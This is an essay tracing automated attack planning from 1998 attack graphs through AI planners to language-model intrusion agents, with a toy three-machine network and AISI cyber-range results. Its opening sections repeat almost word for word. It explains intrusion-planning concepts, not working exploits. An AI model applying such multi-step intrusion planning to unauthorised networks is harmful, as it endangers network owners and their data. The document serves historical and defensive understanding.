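# What earlier research on automated attack planning predicts about language model intrusion agents

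## What is automated attack planning?

Automated attack planning is the use of computer programs to work out the steps an intruder could take through a network to reach a target inside it. Researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1990s, mostly to help defend networks. Since late 2022, they have also used language models that operate software tools, a very different method that has progressed much further.

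Much of the work has aimed to automate the penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Al-Sinani and Mitchell, in *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems*, trace the practice to the "tiger teams" that governments and companies formed in the 1960s to probe their own computers. By the 1990s scanning programs could check a machine for known weaknesses, but people still had to decide what to do with the results.

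A penetration test runs as a loop, which Schwartz (2019) describes in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*. The tester gathers information about the network until they find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a piece of software. They then run an exploit, a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. They use that access to gather more information, and repeat the process until they compromise the target. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry figure of 80 hours for an average test, with some taking several hundred. Automation is appealing because tests take this long and too few people can do them.

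The loop exists because organisations seldom expose their most important machines to the internet. An attacker usually has to take over something less valuable first and work from there. This first machine or account that the attacker controls inside the network is called a foothold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, designs its harder tests to reflect this. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, and take human experts hours to weeks.

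### A small example network

In a simple example, an organisation has three machines, A, B and C, behind a firewall, a device that controls which traffic may pass. An attacker on the internet wants the records on machine C.

| Machine | Role | Reachable from | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public web server | The internet, through the firewall | A known flaw in its software |
| B | An administrator's computer | A | A known flaw in its software |
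| C | Database holding the records | A and B | No known flaw, but it accepts a password stored on B |

The firewall lets outside traffic reach only A. Once the attacker controls A, they can reach both B and C, but they can't break into C directly because it has no flaw to exploit and they don't have its password. They must first capture A, then capture B, read the password stored there, and use it to log in to C.

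A scanner that checks machines one at a time would flag A and B and pass C as sound. Phillips and Swiler made this complaint about the scanners of 1998 in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. They observed that these tools gave administrators a list of fixes but did not identify linked attacks, which could do more harm together than any one of them alone.

The owner of this network can fill in the whole table, but the attacker starts with part of the first row, perhaps only the address of A, and has to discover the rest during the attack. Much of the history of automated attack planning depends on whether a program starts with the owner's knowledge or the attacker's.

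An attack graph program starts with the full table, as the network's owner would have it, and a library of known attack steps. It joins the steps wherever the result of one supplies the conditions for the next, and produces a map of the ways to reach the target. For this network, the map has a single route, through A and B to C.

A classical planner computes a sequence of actions that reaches a goal when the starting state and the effects of every action are known. Given the same table, it would return one plan, consisting of the four steps of the detour. Some later planners used a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), which models acting when the true state is hidden and must be inferred from observations. Such a planner would have only probabilities for what B is running, and might scan B before choosing an exploit.

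A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It would repeatedly attack a simulated copy of the network, earn points for reaching C, and gradually learn not to attack C until it had the password.

A language model intrusion agent is a language model that operates software tools in a loop to break into a network. It does not need to be given the table. It would run a scan, read the output, choose an action to try, read the result, and continue until it reached C or ran out of budget.

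### Choosing, finding and executing

Reaching C takes three separate kinds of work. The first is finding weaknesses in A and B, either by matching a software version to a public list of flaws or by discovering a flaw that nobody has reported. The second is choosing the steps, which here means recognizing that the attacker must capture B before C. The third is executing those steps, which means turning "capture B from A" into commands that work on that particular computer and detecting when they fail.

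Attack planning systems built before language models mostly chose which flaws to exploit from those their designers supplied. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) details the planning model used by the security company Core Security, in which every exploit action represents an exploit of a vulnerability already on record. Phillips and Swiler's attack graph could combine known steps into attacks that nobody had written down before, which helped defenders, but somebody still had to find the underlying flaws first.

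Most of this earlier work also left out execution. Hoffmann wrote that Core Security's planner was useful in practice for finding relevant attacks "as opposed to actually executing them". Finding an attack here meant finding a route through a network whose flaws were already in the model. A decade later, in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide an automated tester into a planner, an executor and a perceptor, which turns tool output and error messages into a form the planner can use. They write that earlier work based on formal models either dealt with oversimplified scenarios or produced abstract plans with no concrete commands. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that the probabilistic planners offered a theory of planning but left out the implementation.

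Those two papers share several authors and each presents its own language model system, so the researchers have a reason to emphasize the gap. Hoffmann had the opposite interest, because he had advised Core Security and written the planner its tool drew on. He still describes the same limit, which makes the point fairly reliable.

Some older systems did issue commands themselves. *HARMer* (2020), which describes a system for carrying out attacks automatically on a real network, also lists planners that other groups had built into penetration testing tools and into Caldera, an automated system that plays the attacker in security exercises. Wang and colleagues note that these older systems could issue commands only within a very narrow range, such as a small set of ready-made exploits.

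For the example network, a planner from 2010 would have produced the four-step detour almost at once. If the exploit for B crashed the machine, or a scan left it unclear which version of the software B was running, the planner couldn't help and a person had to deal with the problem.

### From 1998 to 2026

- 1998: At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, Phillips and Swiler propose a system that generates attack graphs automatically from a description of a network, a library of attack steps and a profile of the attacker.
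- 2000 to 2002: Several researchers argue for the monotonic assumption, the simplification that an attacker never loses access once it is gained. By Hoffmann's account the field adopted it widely.
- 2005: Boddy and colleagues bring the problem to AI planning, the branch of AI concerned with computing sequences of actions. A version of their model becomes a test problem in the 2008 International Planning Competition.
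- 2010: Core Security begins to use a classical planner in Core IMPACT, its commercial penetration testing tool.
- 2011 and 2012: Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann recast the task as a POMDP, so that the simulated attacker no longer knows how each machine is set up.
- 2018: Schwartz submits a thesis at the University of Queensland on reinforcement learning for automated penetration testing, the first such study of which its author was aware.
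- Late 2022 onward: Researchers begin building penetration testing systems on language models. Early studies, Al-Sinani and Mitchell report, showed that models such as GPT-3.5 could suggest commands and interpret what came back.
- December 2025: Wang and colleagues find that Claude Code, a general coding agent used as it comes, outperforms every earlier penetration testing system in their comparison.
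- April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The test is a cyber range, a purpose-built network on which attacks can be tried safely, and AISI puts its size at about 20 machines.
- December 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve a harder range in every completed run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route through it. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, a condition that AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses because the public versions have them on.

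### What counts as a prediction

The people who built the older systems seldom predicted whether or when a computer would be able to break into a network on its own. Their few explicit forecasts mostly concern their own tools. In 1998 Phillips and Swiler warned that keeping the description of a network up to date by hand would be tedious and error-prone, and could seriously limit their system's usefulness. They hoped that software would eventually collect the information instead. Twenty years later Schwartz wrote that reinforcement learning still needed algorithms that could handle larger networks, and tests in more realistic simulators, before it could be used commercially.

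Hoffmann called the realistic simulation of a human hacker a "grand vision" and arguably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as artificial intelligence as a whole. He reasoned that guessing a password takes common sense about people, and that an attacker who deceives staff through a social network may have to pass for human in conversation, which is the Turing test.

Hoffmann was writing about imitating a hacker, and a program might reach machine C by a route or at a pace that no human would choose. So I don't think the text quite supports a forecast that automated intruders would have to wait for human-level AI.

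## What is automated attack planning?

Automated attack planning is the use of computer programs to work out the steps an intruder could take through a computer network to reach a target inside it. Researchers have worked on this since the late 1990s, mostly to help network defenders. Since late 2022 they have also used language models that operate software tools.

Much of the work has aimed at automating the penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in its page *CHECK penetration testing*, defines such a test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Al-Sinani and Mitchell, in *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems*, trace the practice to the "tiger teams" that governments and companies formed in the 1960s to probe their own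 computers. By the 1990s scanning programs could check a machine for known weaknesses, but people still had to decide what to do with the results.

*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2019) describes the general form of a penetration test as a loop. The tester gathers information about the network until they find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a piece of software. The tester then runs an exploit, a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. With that access, the tester can gather more information, and repeats these steps until they compromise the target. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry figure of 80 hours for an average test, with some taking several hundred. Skilled testers are also scarce, and most papers on automation open with one or both of these facts.

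The loop exists because organisations seldom expose their most important machines to the internet. An attacker usually has to take over something less valuable first and work from there. The first machine or account that the attacker controls inside the network is called a foothold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds its harder tests around attacks that unfold in stages like this. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and several parts of a network, and take human experts from many hours to weeks.

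### A small example network

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. An organisation has three machines, A, B and C, behind a firewall, a device that controls which traffic may pass. An attacker on the internet wants the records on machine C.

| Machine | Role | Reachable from | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public web server | The internet, through the firewall | A known flaw in its software |
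| B | An administrator's computer | A | A known flaw in its software |
| C | Database holding the records | A and B | No known flaw, but it accepts a password stored on B |

The firewall lets outside traffic reach only A. Once the attacker controls A, they can reach both B and C, but they can't break into C directly because it has no known flaw and they have no password. They must first capture B, read the password there, and then use it to log in to C.

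A scanner that checks machines one at a time would flag A and B but pass C as sound. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler complained that the scanners of the day gave administrators a set of items to fix but did not identify linked attacks, which could do more harm than any single attack.

The owner of this network can fill in the whole table, but the attacker starts with part of the first row, perhaps only the address of A, and has to discover the rest on the way. Much of the history of automated attack planning depends on whether a program starts with the full table or with only what the attacker has.

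An attack graph program starts with the information the network's owner has. It takes the full table and a library of known attack steps, links steps wherever the result of one supplies the conditions for the next, and maps the ways to reach the target. For this network, the map has a single route, through A and B to C.

A classical planner starts from a known state and the known effect of every action, and computes a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Given the same table, it would return one plan, the four-step detour. Some later planners used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models acting when the true state is hidden and the program must infer it from observations. Such a planner would have only probabilities for what B is running, so it might scan B before choosing an exploit.

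A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It would attack a simulated copy of the network repeatedly, earn points for reaching C, and gradually learn not to attack C until it had the password.

A language model intrusion agent is a language model that operates software tools in a loop to break into a network. It does not need to be given the table. It would run a scan, read the output, choose an action, read the result, and continue until it reached C or ran out of budget.

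### Choosing, finding and executing

Reaching C takes three kinds of work. The first is finding flaws in A and B, either by matching a software version to a public list of known flaws or by discovering one that nobody has reported. The second is choosing steps, which here means recognizing that the attacker must capture B before C. The third is executing those steps, which means turning "capture B from A" into commands that work on that particular computer and detecting when they fail.

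Attack planning systems built before language models mostly chose among flaws that their designers supplied as input. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) details the planning model used by the security company Core Security, in which every attack action represents an exploit of a vulnerability already on record. The system that Phillips and Swiler proposed could combine known steps into attacks that nobody had written down before. That was a real gain for defenders, but the new attacks still depended on somebody having found the flaws.

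Earlier research also mostly left out execution. Hoffmann wrote that Core Security's planner was useful in practice for finding relevant attacks "as opposed to actually executing them". Finding an attack here meant finding a route through a network whose flaws were already in the model. A decade later, in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided an automated tester into a planner, an executor and a perceptor, which turns tool output and error messages into a form the planner can use. They write that earlier work based on formal models either dealt with oversimplified scenarios or produced abstract plans with no concrete commands. ChainReactor, one of the planners they discuss, generated attack plans but left human operators to carry them out. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that the probabilistic planners offered a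 theory of planning but left out the implementation.

Those two papers share several authors, and each presents its own language model system, which gives the researchers a reason to emphasize the gap. But Hoffmann described the same limit despite having advised Core Security and written the planner its tool drew on, so the point is fairly reliable.

Some older systems did issue commands. *HARMer* (2020) describes a system for carrying out attacks automatically on a real network, and it also lists planners that other groups had built into penetration testing tools and into Caldera, an automated system for playing the attacker in security exercises. But Wang and colleagues note that the older systems that issued commands could do so only within a very narrow range, such as a small set of ready-made exploits.

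Given the full table for the example network, a classical planner would have returned the four-step detour almost at once. It could not have helped if the exploit for B crashed the machine or if a scan left B's software version unclear, so a person dealt with those problems.

### From 1998 to 2026

- 1998: At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, Phillips and Swiler propose a system that generates attack graphs automatically from a description of a network, a library of attack steps and a profile of the attacker.
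- 2000 to 2002: Several researchers argue for the monotonic assumption, the simplification that an attacker never loses access after gaining it. By Hoffmann's account the field adopted it widely.
- 2005: Boddy and colleagues bring the problem to AI planning, the branch of AI concerned with computing sequences of actions. Their work leads to a cybersecurity problem in the 2008 International Planning Competition.
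- 2010: Core Security begins to use a classical planner in Core IMPACT, its commercial penetration testing tool.
- 2011 and 2012: Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann recast the task as a POMDP, so that the simulated attacker no longer knows how each machine is set up.
- 2018: Schwartz submits a thesis at the University of Queensland on reinforcement learning for automated penetration testing, the first such study of which its author was aware.
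- Late 2022 onward: Researchers begin building penetration testing systems on language models. Early studies, Al-Sinani and Mitchell report, showed that models such as GPT-3.5 could suggest commands and interpret what came back.
- December 2025: Wang and colleagues find that Claude Code, a general coding agent in its standard form, outperforms every earlier penetration testing system in their comparison.
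- April 2026: AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The test is a cyber range, a purpose-built network on which researchers can try attacks safely, and AISI puts its size at about 20 machines.
- December 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve a harder range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders deliberately planted no route through it. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions, do not reflect performance where those safeguards are active.

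### What counts as a prediction

The people who built the older systems seldom predicted whether or when a computer would be able to break into a network on its own. Their few explicit forecasts mostly concern their own tools. In 1998 Phillips and Swiler warned that updating the description of a network by hand would be tedious and error-prone, and could seriously limit their system's usefulness. They hoped that software would eventually collect most of the information. Twenty years later Schwartz wrote that reinforcement learning still needed algorithms that could handle larger networks, and tests in more realistic simulators, before it could be used commercially.

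Hoffmann went furthest, calling the realistic simulation of a human hacker a "grand vision" and arguably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as artificial intelligence as a whole. Hoffmann's reasons were that guessing a password takes common sense, and that an attacker who deceives staff through a social network may have to pass for human in conversation, which is the Turing test. This claim is about imitating a hacker. A program might reach machine C by a route or at a pace that no human would choose, so the claim doesn't quite amount to a forecast that automated intruders would have to wait for human-level AI.

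We therefore have to infer most of the older research's predictions from the reasons its systems fell short. If a program failed because it lacked some ability, later programs should get further if they have that ability and stall at the same point if they don't. Al-Sinani and Mitchell offer a typical diagnosis: the older methods assumed extensive prior knowledge of the target and produced static plans that adapted poorly. If they are right, an agent that fills in the table itself by reading scan results should reach C in cases where a classical planner could not start. If the main obstacle was instead the number of possible routes, better reading would help little, and agents should manage three machines but fail to find a route among several hundred. Both explanations could be correct, for networks of different sizes.

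These inferences are made in hindsight and are weaker than they look. The older systems usually lacked several things at once, so their failures can rarely be traced to one cause. Many were also never designed to act as intruders. Core IMPACT's planner showed human security staff dangerous combinations of flaws, and it did this well enough to succeed commercially. Hoffmann's survey is based on the assumption that nobody would carry out the plans. If a program produced only a plan because its users wanted only a plan, that is not evidence of how hard the plan would have been to carry out.

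## How did attack graphs work, and did their size stop them?

In 2002 security teams were still drawing attack graphs by hand. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) called these graphs gigantic and the work tedious, error-prone and impractical for large systems. Programs could draw the graphs instead, but with early programs the graphs grew so fast with the size of the network that one for just five machines could take two hours to generate.

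### Graphs of the whole network

Phillips and Swiler credited the basic idea to Fred Cohen, a colleague at Sandia. In their 1998 design, each node represents a stage of an attack and records which machines the attacker has reached, the level of access gained on each, and any changes made, such as a severed connection or an altered file permission. Each edge represents a single action. To build the graph, the program can start at the attacker's goal and search its library for steps that would achieve it. It adds a node for the situation each step requires, and works backwards until it reaches a situation the attacker is already in.

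Each edge carries a weight, either an estimated cost to the attacker or an estimated probability of success. With costs, the cheapest attack is the shortest path through the graph, and standard algorithms find shortest paths very quickly. Probabilities need one more step. If the actions on a route succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, the whole route succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

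−log(p₁p₂…pₖ) = (−log p₁) + (−log p₂) + … + (−log pₖ)

The program can therefore give each edge the weight −log p, which makes the shortest path the attack most likely to succeed. Finding a route through a finished graph was easy from the start, but building the graph was hard.

Phillips and Swiler expected this. They wrote that creating a node for every possible subset of machines would be "impossible even for small systems", so the user would have to choose carefully which machines to group together. They also admitted that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size. By 2001 they and two colleagues had a working tool. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) reports that the tool's published example had two hosts (machines on a network) and five vulnerabilities.

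Other researchers borrowed model checking, a technique engineers use to find design errors in circuits and communication protocols. A model checker takes a model of a system and a property the system should always have, then searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property. In 2000, Ritchey and Ammann applied this to a network of four hosts, which they modeled by hand. Their property was that the attacker never reaches the target, so any sequence that broke it was an attack.

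An ordinary model checker stops after finding one such sequence. Sheyner (2004), in *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs*, explains why this is a poor fit for network defenders. Engineers can fix the error and rerun the checker until it finds no more. But nobody can remove every weakness from a working network, so administrators need to see all the attacks before deciding which ones to block.

In 2002, Sheyner and four colleagues modified a model checker to produce every attack that reaches a given goal. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint their paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Each node in the graph is a state of the whole network, consisting of the services running on each host, the connections possible between hosts, and the attacker's access to each host. Each attack step is a rule that lists the conditions the attacker and the network must meet beforehand,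 and how the step changes both. The program finds every state the attacker can reach, discards those that cannot lead to the goal, and keeps the steps that connect the rest. The paper proves that the resulting graph contains every attack the model allows and nothing irrelevant to the goal.

The test network had an intrusion detection system, four kinds of attack step and three hosts, counting the attacker's own. Each state took 91 bits to describe, which allows about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations. The attacker could reach only 101 of these, and the program finished in about 5 seconds. A larger version of the network had five hosts, eight kinds of attack step, several additional vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings. Its graph had 6,190 reachable states and 68,364 edges, and took two hours to build.

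Lippmann, who had been one of the paper's five authors, and Ingols cite this jump as evidence that the method scales poorly. The two hours are a poor measure of the method, because model checking took only five minutes and the rest went on the team's own code for generating the graph, which they were still trying to speed up. The growth in states is better evidence, since two more hosts, along with the other additions, multiplied the reachable states by about 61.

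A later test supports this. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran Sheyner's tool on ten hosts with five vulnerabilities each. It took about 15 minutes, so the code had probably improved, but the graph had 10 million edges. A faster computer would have shortened the wait but not made the graph any easier for an administrator to read.

Much of these graphs' size comes from repetition. Ou and colleagues point out that many paths differ only in the order of independent steps. An attacker can take ten independent steps in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders, all of which lead to the same position. To represent every combination of completed steps, the graph needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states.

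When Lippmann and Ingols reviewed the field in March 2005, they found no system that had analysed a network of more than 20 hosts. They thought most methods would be impractical beyond a few hundred hosts. Large organisations needed graphs for 10,000 to 100,000 hosts, and they thought only methods whose computation grew linearly or quadratically with the number of hosts would be usable at that size.

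### The monotonic assumption

Three years earlier, in 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik had proposed the main idea for avoiding this problem, which was to build attack graphs on the monotonic assumption that an attacker never loses access. More exactly, they assumed that no attack step destroys a condition that another step needs.

A program that makes this assumption does not have to consider states of the whole network. It keeps one list of facts about what the attacker has, and never crosses anything off. On the example network of machines A, B and C, it would work like this:

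1. The list starts with one fact: the attacker is on the internet.
2. The internet can reach A, and A has a known flaw, so the program adds "controls A".
3. A can reach B, and B has a known flaw, so the program adds "controls B".
4. B stores the password for C, so the program adds "has the password".
5. A can reach C, and C accepts the password, so the program adds "controls C".
6. The program goes through the rules again, finds nothing to add, and stops.

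One list is enough because a step that is possible with a certain set of facts is still possible with a larger set. An attacker who could take either of two routes can therefore take both, one after the other, so the program doesn't need to track them as separate histories. The final list is the same whatever the order of steps, and the attacker can reach the target if and only if the target is on it.

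A network of 40 hosts, each of which the attacker either controls or does not, has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about 1.1 trillion. A graph of whole-network states has to allow for all of them, while the list holds at most 40 facts about which hosts the attacker controls.

To fill the list, the program checks whether control of one host gives the attacker a way into another. There are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs of hosts, and the attacker's own machine adds 40 more, for 1,600 checks. The simplest version repeats all 1,600 checks until a pass adds nothing. Every pass but the last adds at least one fact, so it needs at most 41 passes, or 65,600 checks. A more efficient program checks each pair only once, when the attacker gains control of the first host in it, and needs 1,600 checks in total. Adding a forty-first host doubles the number of states but adds only one fact and 80 ordered pairs of hosts.

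The first kind of growth is exponential, because each new host multiplies the work. The second is polynomial, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of hosts.

Real models have larger counts because they distinguish levels of access and list many services, so they hold more than one fact per host. Ammann and colleagues give |A|² × |E| as an upper limit on their algorithm's work, where |A| is the number of conditions in the model and |E| is the number of possible exploits. Ou and colleagues estimate that both numbers grow with the square of the number of hosts, N, which makes the limit N⁶. They call this estimate very conservative.

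| Hosts (N) | Whole-network states (2ᴺ) | Ammann and colleagues' upper limit (N⁶) | Ordered pairs of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 million | 90 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 4.1 billion | 1,560 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 10¹⁸ | 999,000 |

On this simplified count, the polynomial limit is larger than the number of states for ten hosts and falls below it only at about 30. At 1,000 hosts the limit is 10¹⁸, which is still far too much work to be a useful guarantee. Ammann and colleagues expected the method to reach tens or hundreds of hosts, and they demonstrated it by hand on three. They had shown that the explosion came from the way earlier programs represented an attack, but not yet how fast a program built on the new representation could run.

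### MulVAL and NetSPA

Within months of Lippmann and Ingols's review, Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) at Princeton published an answer, *MulVAL*, which described a network in Datalog, a programming language that derives new facts from given ones using logical rules. MulVAL had 24 rules about general kinds of attack. One covered multi-step attacks: if the attacker controls one machine, and the network lets that machine connect to a second, then the attacker can connect to the second. Because no rule mentioned a particular vulnerability, the user could add a new vulnerability as a fact without changing the rules. The software stored each fact it derived and never derived the same one twice.

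MulVAL analysed a synthetic network of 1,000 hosts in 3.85 seconds and one of 2,000 in 15.8 seconds. Doubling the hosts roughly quadrupled the time, which is consistent with quadratic growth. The hosts were all similar Linux machines in three roles, so the test networks were more uniform than a real organisation's network.

MulVAL's speed also made it practical to test the effects of flaws that nobody had reported. In one test, it checked whether a network of 1,000 hosts running 20 kinds of software would still be secure if any two of the 20 had such flaws. It checked all 190 pairs in 273 seconds. MulVAL had no means of discovering these flaws and could only work out their consequences.

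A year later Ou, Boyer and McQueen extended MulVAL to draw complete attack graphs. Each node in these graphs is a single statement, such as "the attacker controls B", whereas each of Sheyner's nodes was a snapshot of the entire network. Edges connect each statement to the facts that make it true. Ou and his colleagues proved that the size of such a graph grows at most with the square of the number of hosts, and built graphs for 1,000 hosts that could all connect to one another. The largest nearly filled the computer's one gigabyte of memory. They also compared MulVAL's running time with that of Sheyner's tool. The difference in seconds means little because they ran Sheyner's tool on a slower computer, but its time grew exponentially, while MulVAL's grew somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of hosts.

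Some exponential problems remained. The original MulVAL could also print each attack route separately, but this feature became impractical on a real network of only 20 machines, because even a small graph can contain an enormous number of routes. Sheyner and colleagues had also proved that finding the smallest set of attack steps to block is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An administrator can avoid both problems by reading the graph without listing its routes and by accepting a set of fixes that works, even if it may not be the smallest.

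MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where Lippmann and Ingols worked, went further with a tool called NetSPA. The first version, from 2002, analyzed a 17-host network in under 90 seconds, but only when limited to looking three steps ahead. In October 2005, six months after the review, *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) reported trials on real networks of up to 3,400 hosts.

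Part of the improvement came from grouping hosts. Working out which hosts can connect to which takes a lot of computation when firewalls contain hundreds of rules, so NetSPA does it only when the graph requires it, and treats hosts that the firewalls handle identically as one group. The team also simplified the attacker by assuming that anyone who can reach a vulnerability will exploit it, however much skill that takes. In support, they cite an analysis of vulnerabilities announced in the first half of 2004, which found that roughly 70% were easy to exploit and that when exploit code had to be written, it appeared after six days on average.

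Later versions used a new type of graph that scales almost in proportion to the size of a typical network, according to the abstracts in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Publications*. The 2009 version also covers unreported flaws and attacks on programs that employees use, such as those that open files from the internet.

| System | Largest simulated network | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| MulVAL, 2005 | 2,000 hosts in 15.8 seconds | 3 hosts |
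| NetSPA, 2005 | Over 40,000 hosts | Up to 3,400 hosts |
| NetSPA, 2006 | Over 50,000 hosts in under 4 minutes | Over 250 hosts |
| NetSPA, 2009 | Over 40,000 hosts in under 2 minutes | 85 hosts |

The real networks were small, but the tools found problems in them. MulVAL found a flaw that exposed users' files to outsiders, which the administrators then patched. In 2006, NetSPA helped uncover a configuration error that nobody had known about.

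### What the assumption gives up

Real attackers do lose access, for example when an exploit crashes the program it targets and that program was the only way in. If the exploit for machine B crashed B before the attacker had read the password, the attacker could no longer reach C, but a tool that relies on the monotonic assumption would still list C as reachable.

Lippmann and Ingols note that, for this reason, Ammann and colleagues' method cannot represent attacks meant to disable a machine or service, or the disabling side effects of other attacks. It may also fail to record changes the intruder makes along the way, such as new passwords, which investigators would want to know about after a break-in. Separately, the method requires a record in advance of which hosts can connect to which, so it misses attacks in which the intruder takes over a firewall and rewrites its rules.

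A defender can tolerate ignoring crashes, because that makes the attacker look more capable than they are. Ignoring rewritten firewall rules is more serious, because it makes the attacker look less capable and could leave a real route out of the graph.

Ou and colleagues defend the monotonic assumption. They argue that almost every attack, including those that break something, is possible because of some fact about how the network is set up, and that their graphs are meant to find those facts. They had encountered no case in which the assumption caused a problem. Their argument is convincing for a defender who wants to know what to fix, but someone carrying out the attack also needs to know which steps are risky, which to take first, and what remains possible if one goes wrong. The graph cannot help with any of this, because it assumes that an attempt never leaves the attacker worse off.

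Some researchers tried to model attack steps that disable other steps. In 2004 Dawkins and Hale suggested storing at each node only what had changed since the previous one, which allows for such steps and saves memory. Their tool still built the full graph of possible attacks, and they tested it on only four hosts.

### Was computation still the obstacle after 2009?

Defenders wanted to know which machines an attacker might reach, and the size of attack graphs did not stop them from finding out. Given a description of a network and a list of its flaws, a program on an ordinary computer could work this out in minutes for networks as large as those of most big organisations. The largest results come from simulations, and simulated hosts probably fall into groups more neatly than real ones, which favours a tool like NetSPA. But the 2005 trials on 3,400 real hosts make it unlikely that the simulations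 alone explain the speed. Slow computation also cannot explain why the 2009 paper analysed a real network of only 85 hosts.

Later work on attack graphs still describes size as a problem. *Scalable Attack Graph Generation*, a conference paper about spreading the work over many computers, reports exponential growth that often makes an exhaustive search impractical. That growth affects graphs that track the full state of the network, and the monotonic assumption avoids it. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023), a survey of 70 types of graph, says that the problems Lippmann and Ingols raised in 2005 remain partly unresolved. Those problems include both scaling and the difficulty of obtaining the information that the graphs need. *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks* (Janse van Rensburg, 2018), an Oxford thesis, says that defenders could easily identify their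 worst weaknesses if they had an accurate, current and sufficiently detailed model.

Intruders have an easier problem than these programs solved in one respect, because they need only one route. Defenders wanted every route, which is why Sheyner went beyond the single attack that a model checker normally returns. The history of attack graphs therefore gives little reason to think that an automated intruder would fail in a large network simply because there are too many routes. If an agent manages three machines but fails among several hundred, the cause is more likely to be something these programs never faced. They started with the owner's full description of the network and didn't have to recover from failed steps.

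## What did AI planning add, and why was incomplete knowledge so hard?

Like attack graph programs, the first AI planners started from a complete description of the network. At first, planning gave programs a wider range of steps to combine. Around 2011, researchers began to plan for an attacker who doesn't know what the machines ahead are running. The number of possibilities exploded again, and this time the monotonic assumption did not help.

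### Keys, passwords and trusting colleagues

An employee who wants to steal a document has options that an outside attacker lacks, such as walking into a colleague's office. Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005), in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, used a planner to generate such insider attacks. They described an office and its computers in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the facts that can be true and the actions that can change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before someone takes it, and effects, which hold afterwards. To pick up a key, for example, a person must be in the same room as the key. Afterwards the person is carrying it, and it is no longer in the room. The preconditions and effects of all the actions make up the action model.

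The office model had 56 actions, which covered computers, email, doors and locks, and colleagues who trust one another's instructions. The planner was Metric-FF, a general-purpose program by Hoffmann. It searches forward from the starting state and estimates each state's distance to the goal by solving an easier problem, in which no action ever undoes anything. Attack graph programs made the same simplification, the monotonic assumption, and took the answer to the easier problem as their result. Metric-FF uses that answer only to decide where to search next, and its finished plans account for every effect in the model.

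In the test, an insider called Bob wanted to read a secret document. The simulated office had four computers, a firewall, an administrator called Adam and a gullible colleague called Greg. In the first plan, which had 28 steps, Bob captured the administrator's password as it crossed the network and used it to give himself access. The team changed the firewall to prevent this and ran the planner again. In the new plan, Bob walked into Greg's office and read the document over his shoulder, so the team took away Bob's access to it. They blocked seven attacks in this way before the planner found no more. Then they made Adam a second insider, and the planner found two more attacks. The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and the planner computed each in under five seconds.

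People had to write the office model by hand, and this was the harder part. If the model was too abstract, the planner returned plans as vague as "gain control of the server, then read the document". If it was too detailed, it took a lot of work to build and soon went out of date. Adding an action could also mean changing old ones. For example, to add an attack that recovers secrets from temporary storage on a disk, the team would have to revise every existing action that might leave a secret there. Experts who reviewed the model approved of its level of detail but thought a realistic model would need to be about ten times larger.

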